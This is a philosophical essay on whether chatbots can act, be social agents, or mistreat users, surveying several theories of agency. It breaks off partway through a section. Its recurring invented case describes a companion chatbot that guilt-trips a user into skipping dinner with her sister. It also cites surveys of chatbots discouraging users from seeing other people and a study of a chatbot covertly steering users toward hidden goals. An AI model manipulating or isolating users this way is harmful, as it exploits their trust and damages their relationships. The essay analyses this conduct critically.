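# Can Chatbots Be Morally Judged for How They Treat People?

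## What it means to judge a chatbot's conduct

A chatbot is a computer program that holds conversations with people. Nearly all widely used chatbots today run on a large language model, a system trained on a vast amount of text to continue whatever a user types. ELIZA, a much earlier chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum created in the mid-1960s, imitated a psychotherapist by matching patterns in a user's sentences and turning them back into questions. A companion chatbot is one that a company designs, or that people use, for friendship, romance or emotional support. Shevlin, in *Ethics at the frontier of human-AI relationships*, uses the term "Social AI" for products that companies develop for these purposes, such as Replika, which launched in 2017. The boundary between companion chatbots and others is loose because someone can use ChatGPT for coding at one moment and for idle chat at the next.

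The Pew Research Center found that 49% of American adults used chatbots in 2026, up from 33% two years earlier, according to TechSpot's *Just 16% of Americans think AI will benefit society* (2026). Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, found in May that 65% had used a large language model in the past week. The two polls asked different questions, so the gap between them doesn't measure growth. Companionship is harder to count. According to the Imagining the Digital Future Center's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 27% of adult internet users in the United States had used a language model for some social or emotional purpose in the previous six months, but the purposes were broad and included amusing oneself. Within that group, 31% considered their chatbot a friend and 9% had used one for romantic chat. A third of the more than 16,000 young people Gallup surveyed around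 the world said they had an AI companion, as Gault (2026) reported in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*. Nearly half of American 9- to 12-year-olds have used a chatbot or companion, according to the Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), even though the most popular ones officially require users to be at least 13.

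Among the language-model users Rainie and Anderson polled, 22% said they had felt manipulated. That is a complaint about how they were treated, which people make about other people but not usually about appliances. Whether it makes sense to accuse a chatbot of manipulation, or only the people behind it, depends partly on whether a chatbot does anything to anyone.

### Acting and behaving

Philosophers distinguish acting from merely behaving. A man who throws his wine over a guest has acted, but if the wine spills on her because someone bumped his elbow, he hasn't done anything to her. Sneezes and shivers are also mere behaviour. "Behaviour" covers any movement or output, while action is a narrower category, and philosophers disagree about what sets it apart.

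*Social Agency for Artifacts* (Symons and Abumusab, 2024) describes the standard view of action, which explains action by intentions and reasons, and traces it to Elizabeth Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) and a 1963 article by Donald Davidson. For Anscombe, an action is intentional when the question "Why?" applies to it in the sense that asks for the person's reason. "Why did you throw the wine?" might get the answer "He insulted my wife," which gives a reason. "Why did you shiver?" gets only a cause, and if the person answers "I didn't know I was doing that," the question doesn't apply. Davidson held that a reason consists of some kind of want and a belief that acting this way will serve it. Unlike Anscombe, he also argued that the want and the belief cause the action.

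In Davidson's example, a man flips a switch because he wants light. He doesn't know that a prowler is outside, and the light warns the prowler that someone is home. The man has warned the prowler without intending to. The standard view can therefore account for unintended harm, but it counts something as an agent only if what it did was intentional under some description.

This is a demanding test for a chatbot. The program would need wants, beliefs and intentions, or something close enough to them, and some philosophers add that it would need to be conscious. Simply asking it Anscombe's question is not enough to tell whether it passes. A chatbot asked why it wrote something will give a reason, usually a sensible one, but Symons and Abumusab observe that chatbots produce these reasons after the fact and arguably lack the internal architecture to reflect on them as an adult would.

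Engineers use the word "agent" far more broadly. In a 2017 textbook that Symons and Abumusab quote, David Poole and Alan Mackworth write that an agent "is something that acts in an environment; it does something." Their examples include worms, dogs, thermostats, airplanes, companies and countries. In another standard textbook, Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig note that every program does something, but they expect a computer agent to operate autonomously, perceive its environment, persist over a long period, adapt to change, and create and pursue goals. A thermostat might barely meet the requirements to perceive and persist, but it never creates a new goal.

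A chatbot easily passes Poole and Mackworth's test. Its record on Russell and Norvig's list is mixed. It takes in what the user writes and adjusts to it, and with a stored memory it can carry on a relationship of sorts for months, but it is doubtful that it ever creates a goal. At a symposium in May 2026, where philosophers and AI researchers discussed whether they mean the same thing by "agency", Hugo Cossette-Lefebvre argued that people pursue ends of their own, while the goals of AI systems come from outside. Jeff Sebo, another speaker, warned against holding machines to a stricter standard than humans, whose goals also depend a good deal on biology and upbringing.

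The symposium did not settle whether language models are agents, according to Facal's (2026) conference report, *Comparative Perspectives on Agency*. Anandi Hattiangadi held that they have no beliefs, desires or intentions and so are not agents in any meaningful sense. Xabier Barandiaran agreed that they are not agents, but because nothing matters to them in the way that outcomes matter to a living thing. Dominic Martin thought the threshold for agency might be lower than people assume. Sebo wanted to drop the yes-or-no question and distinguish minimal agency (goal-directed behaviour that adapts to its surroundings), intentional agency (which adds beliefs, desires and intentions) and rational agency (which adds the ability to examine one's beliefs and desires and revise them for reasons).

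Sebo's advice seems right, at least as a starting point. If thermostats are agents, then we learn almost nothing about whether a chatbot can mistreat anybody by learning that it is an agent. The standard view can instead be too narrow, since a strict version of it has difficulty counting babies and dogs as agents, even though most people think they act.

### Agents, social agents, moral agents and moral patients

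People tend to conflate four statuses in these discussions. An agent is something that acts. A social agent acts among people and responds to their relationships and norms. A moral agent can act for moral reasons and bear responsibility for what it does. A moral patient is a being that others can wrong.

AbuMusab, in *LLMs belong in our social ontology as social agents*, uses examples to distinguish several of these. A robot arm in a factory counts as an agent on an undemanding definition, but it takes no part in social life. Nobody seriously disputes that infants and animals act, yet we do not normally hold them morally responsible. A dog greets its owner, begs, and learns not to take food from the table, but if it steals some anyway, the owner's scolding is closer to training than to blame. The dog can itself be wronged, for example by being kicked, whereas kicking the robot arm wrongs,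 at most, whoever has to pay for the damage.

| | Agent | Social agent | Moral agent | Moral patient |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Factory robot | On the engineers' definition | No | No | No |
| Dog | Yes | To a degree | No | Yes |
| Infant | Yes | To a degree | No | Yes |
| Typical adult | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Some of these entries are debatable. Someone who holds strictly to the standard view may hesitate over the infant's "yes", for instance. But the table shows that responsibility is separate from the capacity to be wronged, because the infant and the dog can be wronged but are not responsible for what they do.

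A chatbot fits none of the rows. It converses far better than a dog or an infant, but it may lack their other capacities. AbuMusab points out that until recently only humans could hold a conversation, and in humans that ability comes with beliefs, intentions and other mental states. So we have little practice judging something that talks like an adult but may have less of an inner life than a dog.

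### Falling short, mistreating, and deserving blame

"That was a bad thing to say" can express judgments of very different seriousness. It may mean only that an output falls short of some standard, as when a translation program gets a verb wrong or a chatbot gives the wrong closing time for a museum. Anything with a function can fail in this way. It is more serious to judge that someone was treated badly, because that person then has grounds for complaint. The remark may have humiliated her, deceived her, or exploited a weakness. Blame is more serious still. To blame someone for the remark is to judge that they deserve resentment for it and owe her an answer.

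One influential account of blame centres on owing an answer. Alexis Morin-Martel, also at the May symposium, drew on P. F. Strawson's distinction between two stances we can take toward others. In the participant stance, we treat someone as answerable, able to explain, apologise and make amends. In the objective stance, we treat them as something to manage. Blame belongs to the participant stance. We might repair a faulty boiler or even get angry at it, but we don't expect it to apologise.

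Making one of these judgments does not settle the next. The wrong closing time falls short of a standard, but it would be strange to say that anyone had mistreated the user if she was only curious and never meant to go. Meeting a standard also does not guarantee decent treatment, because a cruel remark can be accurate, fluent and exactly what a company tuned its product to produce.

Similarly, someone can treat a person badly without being to blame. Suppose a nurse gives a patient the wrong drug because the pharmacy mislabelled the bottle. The patient has a legitimate complaint, and somebody owes her an explanation, but the nurse may have done everything a careful nurse would do. When a two-year-old bites his brother, his parents will tell him that we don't do that to people. He did do something to his brother, but he isn't responsible for it in the way an adult would be.

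Blame can also land some distance from whatever did the damage. Symons and Abumusab discuss a Tesla that crashes on autopilot. To work out how far the driver is at fault, and how far the developers are, we need to know which decisions the software made and which the driver made. We can assess the car's decisions for this purpose without treating the car itself as a fit subject for praise or blame. (Sometimes the search turns up no person who meets the usual conditions of blame, a situation that philosophers call a responsibility gap.)

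The car example is persuasive about tracing fault. It supports judging a machine's outputs against a standard and then following the causes back to people. It doesn't settle whether the machine itself can *treat* someone well or badly, which is largely what the dispute over chatbots is about. Investigators also assess the bolt that failed on a bridge, and nobody concludes that the bolt acted, let alone that it treated the motorists badly. A falling branch can break your arm, but it can't mistreat you. If a chatbot has no intentions, it resembles the branch in that respect, though it also resembles a person because it addresses you in words about your life.

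### Mara and her sister

An invented case illustrates the choices. Mara talks most evenings with a companion chatbot. One night she tells it she is leaving for dinner with her sister. It replies that it will be lonely and that her sister never understood her. Mara stays home. Nobody at the company wrote that reply or knew about it. The language model generated it in keeping with the persona, the character the app presents to her.

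Some users describe something close to this. In the Imagining the Digital Future Center survey, 27% of those who used AI for social or emotional purposes said that their chatbot at times wants to keep them talking, and 6% said that it at times discourages them from talking with other people. That 6% is roughly one in sixty American adults who use the internet. These are users' impressions, and no one checked them against transcripts.

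Judged on accuracy alone, the reply to Mara is poor. The chatbot claims a loneliness it may well be incapable of feeling, and it judges a woman based only on what Mara has typed. The reply looks worse as a way of treating Mara. If a friend had sent the same message, most people would call it guilt-tripping, even if Mara had ignored it and gone to dinner, so the complaint does not depend entirely on the lost evening. The comparison with a friend starts to fail when it comes to blame. A friend would owe Mara an apology, and although the chatbot can write a graceful one on request, it is hard to say what that would settle.

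People who see chatbots as limited social agents would say that the chatbot itself treated Mara badly, but that it can't deserve blame any more than a dog can. Those who reserve moral judgment for people would say that the chatbot did nothing to her in the sense that matters, and that any wrong lies with the humans who made, sold or used it. Others leave open what the machine is and judge the exchange. They would say that using guilt to keep Mara from her sister was a bad way to treat her, whatever produced the words. Finally, some philosophers hold that a machine without consciousness could be a full moral agent. On this view, Mara's chatbot would itself be responsible for how it treated her that evening if it could recognise moral reasons and govern its replies by them.

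## The case that chatbots are limited social agents

If Mara's chatbot treated her badly but isn't to blame, we need an account of how a program without an adult's mind can do anything to anyone. Symons and Abumusab offer one. They think philosophers and technologists have both made the subject harder than it needs to be. Many philosophers take the typical adult human as their model of an agent, see that software is nothing like it, and conclude that talk of artificial agents is confused. Technologists tend to deny that what people do differs in any interesting way from what programs do. For example, after critics called language models "stochastic parrots", meaning that they string words together by probability, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, posted in 2022: "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u".

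Symons and Abumusab want a position between these. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Agency comes in different kinds and degrees.
2. What kind of agency something has, and how much, depends on the domain in which it operates.
3. Chatbots act in the social domain, because they hold conversations that affect people and their relationships.
4. A chatbot's capacity to act in that domain is therefore open to moral evaluation, even though the chatbot lacks much that a typical adult has.

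The conclusion doesn't strictly follow from the three premises. It also needs the assumption that whatever acts in the social domain is open to moral evaluation there, which Symons and Abumusab do little to defend directly. They spend most of their effort on the first premise, because their opponents think agency has a minimum requirement that chatbots don't meet.

### Against an entry requirement

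Symons and Abumusab call their opponents' views threshold accounts. On these views, something is an agent only if it has certain mental capacities, such as intentions. The philosopher Kenneth Himma requires consciousness.

Babies and dogs are already problem cases for the stricter accounts, and Symons and Abumusab add others. A young child or a chimpanzee may grab a toy from someone to play with it, without understanding what it means to take another's things. People with some cognitive disabilities act intentionally but not always rationally. Even typical adults may not always meet a demanding threshold.

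These cases count against setting a very high threshold, but not against having one at all. The child and the chimpanzee both want the toy, so they would meet a threshold that required only wants and behaviour that serves those wants, while chatbots might still not meet it.

Symons and Abumusab also object on practical grounds that threshold accounts make it harder to work out who is responsible for what. They return to the example of the Tesla on autopilot. Its software may make reliable decisions on a motorway, where there is little to keep track of, but be much less reliable in a crowded city centre. The kind of ability matters too. If an ambulance needs to get down a narrow street in Lisbon, pedestrians may expect a car to come very close to a crowded pavement, or even to drive partly onto it. The same manoeuvre could alarm people in San Francisco. A car might be excellent at keeping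 its lane but very bad at responding to these local expectations, in which case it has plenty of one kind of agency and little or no social agency. An investigator who asked only whether the car was an agent would overlook whether the driver or the developers should have known that the autopilot couldn't handle the situation, which could settle the case.

Symons and Abumusab's example of anti-lock brakes is simpler. When sensors detect that a wheel is about to lock, the system releases and reapplies the brake pressure, too fast for the driver to notice, so that the driver can keep steering. The driver decided to brake, and the system extends that action, but it would make no sense to hold the driver responsible for each adjustment. They conclude that we can't assign responsibility just by looking for the kind of agency that goes with human psychology.

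Someone who holds a threshold account can accept nearly all of this. Engineers can establish when the module released the pressure, and a court can find that the driver had no control over it, without anyone calling the brakes an agent. The investigation seems to need only the concepts of control and cause. Still, the brakes are a useful case because they fall somewhere between a driver and a bolt. The control module acts differently depending on whether a wheel is about to lock, so we can ask whether it responded correctly to its situation. That is a richer question than whether a bolt was strong enough to hold, but it is still far from asking whether the module treated anyone well.

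Symons and Abumusab claim that agency in general has no threshold, but they accept one for moral responsibility. They write that people can share responsibility for an accident, but an agent either is or is not morally responsible. They don't say whether a chatbot could ever be morally responsible.

### A bird, a cloud and a chatbot

If agency comes in degrees, it should be possible to say what minimal agency requires. Symons and Abumusab take their answer from *Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009), which sets three conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient. An agent must be an individual, distinct from its surroundings. It must be a source of activity in those surroundings and not just be acted on by them (interactional asymmetry). And it must regulate that activity by some norm, so that it can succeed or fail (normativity).

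Several of the cases that Barandiaran and colleagues discuss meet some conditions and fail others:

| | Individual | Source of the activity | Own norm guides the activity | Agent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gas in a container | No | No | No | No |
| Kitten that its mother is warming | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Person with a Parkinson's tremor | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Bacterium swimming towards food | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

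The kitten's body needs to stay within a certain temperature range, so the warming satisfies one of the kitten's own norms, but the mother does the warming. The tremor comes from the person's own body, but it isn't an attempt to do anything.

Interactional asymmetry is the hardest of the conditions to pin down. It can't just be a matter of who supplies the energy, because a gliding bird lets the wind do most of the work and steers with slight movements of its wings. Nor can it be a matter of which side dominates the interaction. A person who falls off a cliff and a person who dives from it are, for nearly the whole way down, equally in the hands of gravity and the air. Barandiaran and colleagues express the difference in three equations:

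dS/dt = F_Q(S, E)

dE/dt = G_Q(S, E)

Δp = H_T(S), where p is part of Q

S is the state of the agent and E the state of its environment. The first two equations describe how each changes over time, and they are symmetrical, since each change depends on both states. Q is the set of conditions under which the two interact, and p is some of those conditions. The third equation breaks the symmetry. During a limited period T, the agent's own state changes p. The diver starts out with solid ground underfoot, and then a sequence of muscle movements replaces that condition with free fall. The environment typically does nothing equivalent. (Barandiaran and colleagues admit that it is often up to the person building the model what to treat as a condition and what as an ordinary variable, so the equations clarify the idea more than they test for it.)

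Symons and Abumusab contrast the bird with a cloud. The bird changes its path from within, while a cloud drifts wherever its physical make-up and the surrounding air take it and does nothing to set itself apart from that air.

They then apply the conditions to chatbots. For individuality, they point out that a conversation needs distinguishable parties. Denying that people converse with chatbots, on the ground that only agents can converse, assumes the very thing in dispute. They mention a user who told a therapy chatbot "I know you are not real" and then sent it pictures of a family trip to Disneyland. This was a conversation in some sense, even if it is unclear what the user was conversing with. *What's it like to be a chat?* (Keeling and Street, 2026) discusses Jonathan Birch's view that the characters people meet in these conversations are only projections of the user's mind, partly because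 the processing behind one conversation can be spread over several models.

Symons and Abumusab argue that chatbots show interactional asymmetry because they shape conversations on the basis of their internal constraints. Their example is Sparrow, a chatbot that the AI company DeepMind presented in 2022 with 23 rules for ethical conversation. *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026) provides better evidence. In that study, 22 adults chatted for a month with Day, a companion chatbot that had a goal for each conversation, and learned what the goals were only afterwards. The participants set boundaries, Day steered, and control of the conversation emerged turn by turn. The study was small and concerned how people perceived control, but a program that steers a person towards a goal they don't know about is more like an agent than an inanimate thing.

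Symons and Abumusab's case is weakest for the last of the three conditions, normativity. They think that chatbots meet it by adjusting their replies to built-in rules and to the expectations of the people around them.

### Whose norms are they?

Barandiaran and colleagues require that an agent's norms come from within it. A bacterium has to keep its metabolism going or it falls apart, so things can go well or badly for it whether or not anyone is watching. They warn against modelling agency with systems that only satisfy norms from outside, such as one that optimises "according to an externally fixed function". That is close to how companies train chatbots. DeepMind, for example, wrote Sparrow's rules and trained Sparrow to follow them. If Sparrow broke a rule, it failed by DeepMind's standards, but nothing was at stake for Sparrow.

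Individuality is also a problem for chatbots. Barandiaran and colleagues require an agent to mark itself off from its surroundings, as a cell does by continually rebuilding its membrane. It isn't enough that observers can tell it apart, because they can draw such lines wherever they find it useful. Someone might call a desk, a lamp and a computer a "workplace", but nothing in those objects holds them together as one. Mara's ability to distinguish her chatbot's messages from her own therefore wouldn't make the chatbot an individual. In keeping with this view, Barandiaran was among the speakers at the May 2026 symposium who denied that language models are agents.

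A decent reply on behalf of chatbots starts from *Defining Agency*, which does not restrict agency to living things. It allows that a pattern of behaviour, such as a habit, might sustain itself somewhat as a metabolism does. It also allows that social norms may start outside an individual, provided that the individual internalises them. A child who at first says thank you because her parents insist eventually becomes a polite person, and training may do something comparable to a chatbot. After training, the model does not need to consult a list of rules before each reply, because training has changed how it produces replies in general.

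One could even call a chatbot's persona a self-sustaining pattern. The model generates each reply from text that includes its earlier replies, so a chatbot that has said it is lonely will tend to keep saying so.

This reply brings chatbots closer to meeting the 2009 definition, but they probably still fall short. Barandiaran and colleagues add that living up to an internalised norm, or failing to, has some effect on the individual. The polite child cares what people think of her, and she loses something if they stop trusting her. It is hard to find anything equivalent in a chatbot. The persona persists as long as the text supports it, but it does little to protect itself. If Mara asked her companion to talk like a pirate for the rest of the evening, it would very likely do so. If she deleted the app, the company would lose a customer, but the chatbot would not obviously lose anything.

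So chatbots seem to fall short of minimal agency on the definition that Symons and Abumusab borrow. In a footnote, Symons and Abumusab mention a weaker definition they could use instead, which Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders proposed in 2004. On that definition, an agent responds to its environment, can change its state without an outside prompt, and can change the rules by which it does so. Symons and Abumusab regard these conditions as similar to the 2009 ones, but software can meet them much more easily because they don't require that the system's norms be its own.

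### What bacteria have to do with it

AbuMusab made the comparison with bacteria explicit in an earlier conference abstract, *Can Large Language Models as Chatbots be Social Agents?* (2023): "if bacteria are agents, then certainly a chatbot is." A bacterium qualifies as an agent because it keeps itself in existence, which a chatbot doesn't do. The comparison sounds right because a chatbot is so much more sophisticated, but no amount of sophistication or conversational skill makes up for that difference. The abstract also relies on the claim that chatbots have intentions and goals that they want to achieve. AbuMusab's later paper, *LLMs belong in our social ontology as social agents*, takes no position on whether they do.

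Even if chatbots did pass the test for minimal agency, it is unclear what that would tell us about Mara. If minimal agency were enough to make a thing's conduct open to moral evaluation, we would have to morally evaluate the conduct of bacteria, which can make us very ill but can't mistreat us.

Symons and Abumusab's best answer is in their second premise. A chatbot acts in conversation, where people owe each other kindness and honesty, whereas a bacterium acts among chemicals. On this reading, minimal agency is needed only to answer those who say that a chatbot can't act at all, and everything of moral interest comes from the domain in which the chatbot acts. AbuMusab agrees that being an agent in the way a bacterium is isn't enough for the kind of social life at issue. This seems the right way to defend the view, but it means the three conditions add little to the argument, which now depends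 on whether holding a conversation is enough to make something a social agent.

### Is conversation enough?

AbuMusab argues that it is. A chatbot has the capacity to converse if:

1. it takes in what the other party says and gives a coherent and relevant response;
2. it can keep this up for a reasonable length of time and respond appropriately to turns that nobody foresaw;
3. it does both at a reasonable success rate.

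The rate has to be above 50%, and AbuMusab suspects that around 70% or higher would be enough. It need not be 100%, which people don't reach either. Even 70% is a lenient threshold. If each reply independently had a 70% chance of making sense, the chance of ten sensible replies in a row would be about 3%, and few people would want such a companion. Chatbots that run on current language models do far better in everyday conversation, so the exact threshold matters little.

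The second condition better distinguishes one machine from another. A customer-service bot that offers a fixed set of options fails it, and AbuMusab compares such bots to drop-down menus. A teddy bear that says "hi" when a child squeezes its paw also fails, but it would pass if it had a language model inside.

Part of conversing is understanding what people imply. If John asks Jane whether she is coming to the party and she answers that she has to babysit, she means no. AbuMusab cites a 2023 study by Laura Ruis and colleagues in which GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, interpreted such remarks correctly 84% of the time, compared with roughly 86% to 92% for humans. Most other models scored between 40% and 68%, though these results are dated, since OpenAI has replaced GPT-4 several times. AbuMusab uses them to argue that a program could handle this part of conversation almost as well as people,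 even if it had no beliefs about Jane. A critic might answer that working out what Jane means is itself evidence of having beliefs about her. This objection would not defeat AbuMusab's argument, because chatbots would then both converse and have beliefs, and they would still qualify as limited social agents.

The ability to converse is not quite enough to make a chatbot a social agent, because people also have to accept that ability as a qualification. AbuMusab borrows a framework from the philosopher Brian Epstein, who uses the example of a dollar bill. A piece of paper is a dollar because the Bureau of Engraving and Printing printed it, but only because laws and practices give the Bureau's printing that significance. In the same way, a chatbot's ability to converse makes it a social agent only if people generally treat chatbots as partners in conversation. It wouldn't be one if everyone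 regarded chatbots as search engines with a chatty manner. Acceptance alone isn't enough either, since people can't make a chair a social agent by talking to it.

This fits a little awkwardly with what AbuMusab wrote with Symons. They insist that users' opinions can't settle whether a chatbot is an agent, since people are too ready to see minds in things. They add that companies exploit this by building chatbots that call themselves "I" and mention bodies and personal histories they don't have. One way to reconcile the two papers is to say that agency depends on what a thing can do, while its social standing depends partly on how others regard it. A castaway can still chop wood, for example, but can't be a mayor without other people to treat him as one. It would follow that a company can help make its product a social agent by marketing it as a companion. That is perhaps less odd than it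 sounds, since the same marketing is part of what makes a reproachful message from the product hurt.

AbuMusab also has to explain why one ability should be enough for social agency, when adults bring many others to a conversation. AbuMusab thinks it is absurd to require the full set of adult mental capacities, because human sociality evolved gradually and our ancestors must have been social before they had all of them. Requiring the full set would be like defining flight by hollow bones and a minimum wingspan, which would exclude every insect, even though insects and birds both fly with very different anatomies.

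The comparison works for conversation if conversing, like flying, is a matter of performance. Some of what people do in conversation may require more than that. Consoling someone arguably involves caring about her, so a program might not console her in that sense even if its sentences make her feel better. AbuMusab's framework can accommodate this by treating activities like consoling as separate dimensions of social agency, on which a chatbot may score low or not at all. But then a chatbot can qualify as a conversationalist without being capable of kindness or cruelty.

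A similar difficulty affects AbuMusab's answer to the objection that a chatbot has no body and perhaps no mind. AbuMusab argues that we should describe a thing at the level that suits our purpose. A person buying wine looks at the maker, the vintage and the price, while a person tasting it attends to other properties. For a chatbot, AbuMusab argues, the right level is language and conversation. That is reasonable if we want to describe what happens between a chatbot and its user. But if we want to decide whether the chatbot wronged her, what lies beneath the conversation may be what matters, as it is when we want to know whether a hurtful remark was a slip of the tongue.

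### Between a tool and a partner

Other philosophers try to describe this middle ground without relying on bacteria. In *The AI-Stance*, Strasser and Wilby start from Daniel Dennett's view that we can take different stances to explain and predict what something does. With an alarm clock we take the design stance, and expect it to do what its maker designed it to do. With a person we take the intentional stance, and predict behaviour from beliefs and desires. Strasser and Wilby think that the design stance underrates some artificial systems and the intentional stance overrates them. They propose an "AI-stance", on which we treat a system as fully rational about means but as having no rational capacity about ends. It may be very good at working out how to achieve a goal, but it can't choose the goal, compare it with others or reconsider it.

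Strasser and Wilby imagine two people making hollandaise sauce together, one of them forced to at gunpoint. Both may whisk expertly, but they aren't truly collaborating, because the one under threat doesn't share the aim. Strasser and Wilby argue that a machine can't fully share an aim either, since its goals come from its designer or its user.

This describes Mara's evening rather well. Her chatbot found a sentence that kept her at home, and on the AI-stance it never considered whether she *ought* to stay. But Strasser and Wilby's claim that such systems are "completely silent" about ends is too strong for today's chatbots. A chatbot asked whether it is right to keep a woman from her family will discuss the question sensibly, though it is doubtful whether that discussion affects what it does in the next conversation.

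Strasser and Wilby go further than Symons and Abumusab on responsibility. They suggest we might assign some artificial systems a share of moral responsibility within a limited domain, partly because these systems can be too fast for people to intervene and too hard to predict. Those are good reasons to give the people involved a smaller share, but not obviously reasons to give the rest to the machine. For example, a driver isn't responsible for what anti-lock brakes do in a few hundredths of a second, but nobody thinks the brakes are responsible either.

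Strasser and Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Quasi-Sociality*, discuss the same subject using a different term. They suggest that some exchanges with language models are neither mere tool use nor proper social interaction, and that future models might be junior participants in "asymmetric joint actions". For example, when a parent bakes with a three-year-old, the parent supplies the plan and nearly all of the understanding but is not baking alone.

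In *Artificial interactive systems as non-social agents*, Franda and Sansò (2025) accept that this works for children and animals but deny that it works for AI. The three-year-old lacks an adult's intellect but has emotions, which help her connect with the person beside her. Franda and Sansò argue that artificial systems have no emotions, so they can act with a purpose but cannot enter a genuine social relation.

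An experiment that AbuMusab discusses gives them some support. Ouriel Grynszpan and colleagues seated two people on either side of a curtain, each with a knob to turn, and connected the knobs so that each person felt the other's movements. At times a robot secretly took over one of the knobs. The participants still believed they had a human partner, but intentional binding, an unconscious sign of feeling in control of an action's effects, appeared only when the partner was human. AbuMusab reasonably replies that this result has little bearing on conversation. The robot's knob also felt different to the touch, and the experiment measured the participants' responses, which doesn't settle what the robot was.

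If Franda and Sansò are right, that is a serious problem for anyone who wants to call a chatbot a friend, but less of one for anyone who wants to say that a chatbot treated a person badly. A stranger who feels nothing for you can insult you, and people who feel little for others are sometimes very good at manipulating them. But these people have aims of their own, so the comparison addresses chatbots' lack of emotions but not their lack of intentions.

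### From acting to treating someone badly

Symons and Abumusab assume, without defending it, that social action is open to moral evaluation. They say this needn't involve praise or blame. But it could still mean judging that a chatbot's output fell short of some standard or, more strongly, that the chatbot treated someone badly. The car examples support only the weaker judgment, and minimal agency isn't enough to support the stronger one, since bacteria have it.

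The best defence of the stronger judgment rests on the purpose of conversational norms. When Mara mentions that she is off to dinner, it is indecent to make her feel responsible for someone else's loneliness. The norm against doing so protects the listener, who needs that protection just as much when the speaker has a simpler mind than hers, or perhaps no mind. We also apply such norms to speakers who can't answer for what they say. A four-year-old who tells his grandmother that nobody likes her has been unkind to her, even though a sensible adult wouldn't hold it against him for long.

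An opponent will say that the boy at least felt and wanted something, and that the point of calling him unkind is to help him grow up. This objection has some force, since a chatbot won't feel ashamed and the people who can change it are at the company. But it mostly concerns why we say such things to children. The remark to the grandmother would have been unkind even if nobody had ever corrected the boy. Still, the example can't show that a speaker with no wants at all could be unkind, and anyone who thinks unkindness requires some want or feeling won't call a chatbot unkind.

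How we judge Mara's case depends on where the message came from. If someone at the company had written the line "I'll be so lonely without you" and the app displayed it to every user who signed off, the program wouldn't be conversing at that point, because it would show the same words whatever anyone had typed. It would be natural to say that the company had treated Mara badly, as it might have done with a manipulative letter. In the case as described, nobody wrote the reply, so there is no script to blame. The model produced it in response to what Mara had just said and used what she had told it about her sister.

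The limited-agent view explains that difference. On this view, the chatbot treated Mara badly because it responded to her in a way that decent people wouldn't, and at her expense. It doesn't deserve her resentment, and the view leaves open whether anyone at the company does. This judgment is also useful because it directs attention to the chatbot's conduct over time. Someone could check whether it puts the same pressure on other users, does so more often with lonely ones, and stops when they object. Reading the company's instructions to the model might not answer any of these questions.

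The verdict depends on the claim that taking part in a conversation is enough to make something able to treat the other party badly. That claim is plausible, but it goes further than what Symons and Abumusab have argued. Mara may find the distinction between the two messages irrelevant, since they would look much the same on her screen.

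## The case that only people can be judged for what chatbots do

Some philosophers would agree with Mara that the two messages differ very little. Whether an employee wrote the line or a model generated it, it reached her because people built the app and sold it to her, and these philosophers think we can judge only people for what followed. They have three separate arguments. The first is that chatbots lack the kind of mind that action or responsibility requires. The second is that even if chatbots act, they don't act socially. The third is that a chatbot is a fictional character, which can no more wrong its user than the villain of a novel can wrong a reader.

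### Dogs, trees and zombies

*Artificial Agency, Consciousness, and the Criteria for Moral Agency* defines an agent as something that performs acts. Dogs perform acts, but a tree growing leaves does not. In a definition from 2009 that Symons and Abumusab quote, Himma adds that something is an agent if and only if it can have intentional mental states that directly cause what it does. Intentional mental states, in this technical sense, are those that are about something, so they include beliefs and desires as well as intentions. Himma thinks that agency in this sense presupposes a capacity for consciousness. If so, a chatbot without that capacity isn't an agent at all, and therefore isn't a moral agent.

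This denial is broad, but it handles some hard cases better than stricter accounts do. Infants and apes presumably have conscious wants, so requiring such wants would include them while excluding chatbots.

It is less clear why beliefs and desires would require consciousness. Himma's main reason for bringing in consciousness is that praise and censure make sense only for beings that can feel emotions like pride and shame. That explains why blaming a chatbot would be pointless, but not why a chatbot couldn't act, since we can say that a dog took the sausages without first settling whether dogs feel shame.

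Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, compares algorithms to zombies, which in philosophy are imaginary beings physically identical to people but without experiences. A moral zombie would give to charity, insult people and betray them without feeling sympathy or guilt. Véliz argues that such a creature could do great good or, like a hurricane, great harm, but couldn't be a moral agent, and that the same is true of algorithms. Symons and Abumusab object that Véliz sometimes moves from "not a moral agent" to "not an agent", but the argument needs only the claim that algorithms are not moral agents.

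This case depends on what it takes to act for a reason. Suppose a robot sees someone struggling with her shopping and offers to carry it. Véliz holds that the robot is just following an instruction. The shopper's aching arms are not a reason for it, because it has no desire to relieve the ache and no idea what an ache is. Or suppose a woman asks a zombie to get off her foot because it is hurting her. The zombie moves, but if it has never felt pain, it is doubtful that it moved for the reason she gave. Véliz follows David Hume in thinking that beliefs alone can't move anyone to act morally without some feeling.

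Mara could very probably persuade her chatbot, so Véliz's claim that nobody can persuade an algorithm by giving it good reasons now looks dated. If Mara told it that she hadn't seen her sister since their father's funeral, it would likely apologise and tell her to go. Véliz could still answer that the zombie also changes its behaviour when given a reason, and that this isn't enough. A machine that only follows substitutes for moral reasons will eventually go wrong. If it has learned to avoid making people cry, it may refuse to vaccinate children. The warning is fair, but people also misjudge unfamiliar cases. Jen Semler rejects the underlying claim that moral understanding requires consciousness, according to a summary of *Moral Agency Without Consciousness* by the research group MINT Lab.

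Even if Véliz is right about moral agency, it doesn't follow that chatbots can't mistreat people. Véliz thinks psychopaths can't appreciate morality because they lack remorse and sympathy, even though they can be highly intelligent and can talk about moral arguments. Whether or not this makes them less responsible, we would still say that a psychopath treated his victim badly. However, a psychopath has aims of his own, and a chatbot may not.

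Véliz's more practical worry is that if we treat algorithms as moral agents, the people who design and supervise them will escape blame and become careless. Locking a robot in a cell would only be for show. This is a good reason not to blame chatbots, but people who call them limited social agents don't propose blaming them. Blaming one party also doesn't have to reduce another's blame. If a gang leader sends someone to rob a shop, both can be fully to blame.

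### Speed bumps and potholes

In *From Moral Agents to Moral Factors*, Brey (2014) denies that ordinary artifacts are agents of any kind. On Brey's account, actions depend on beliefs, desires and a capacity for rational thought. Hard cases weaken this account somewhat, because an infant would struggle to meet the rationality requirement. But Brey could relax that requirement and still exclude artifacts, because they have no beliefs or desires.

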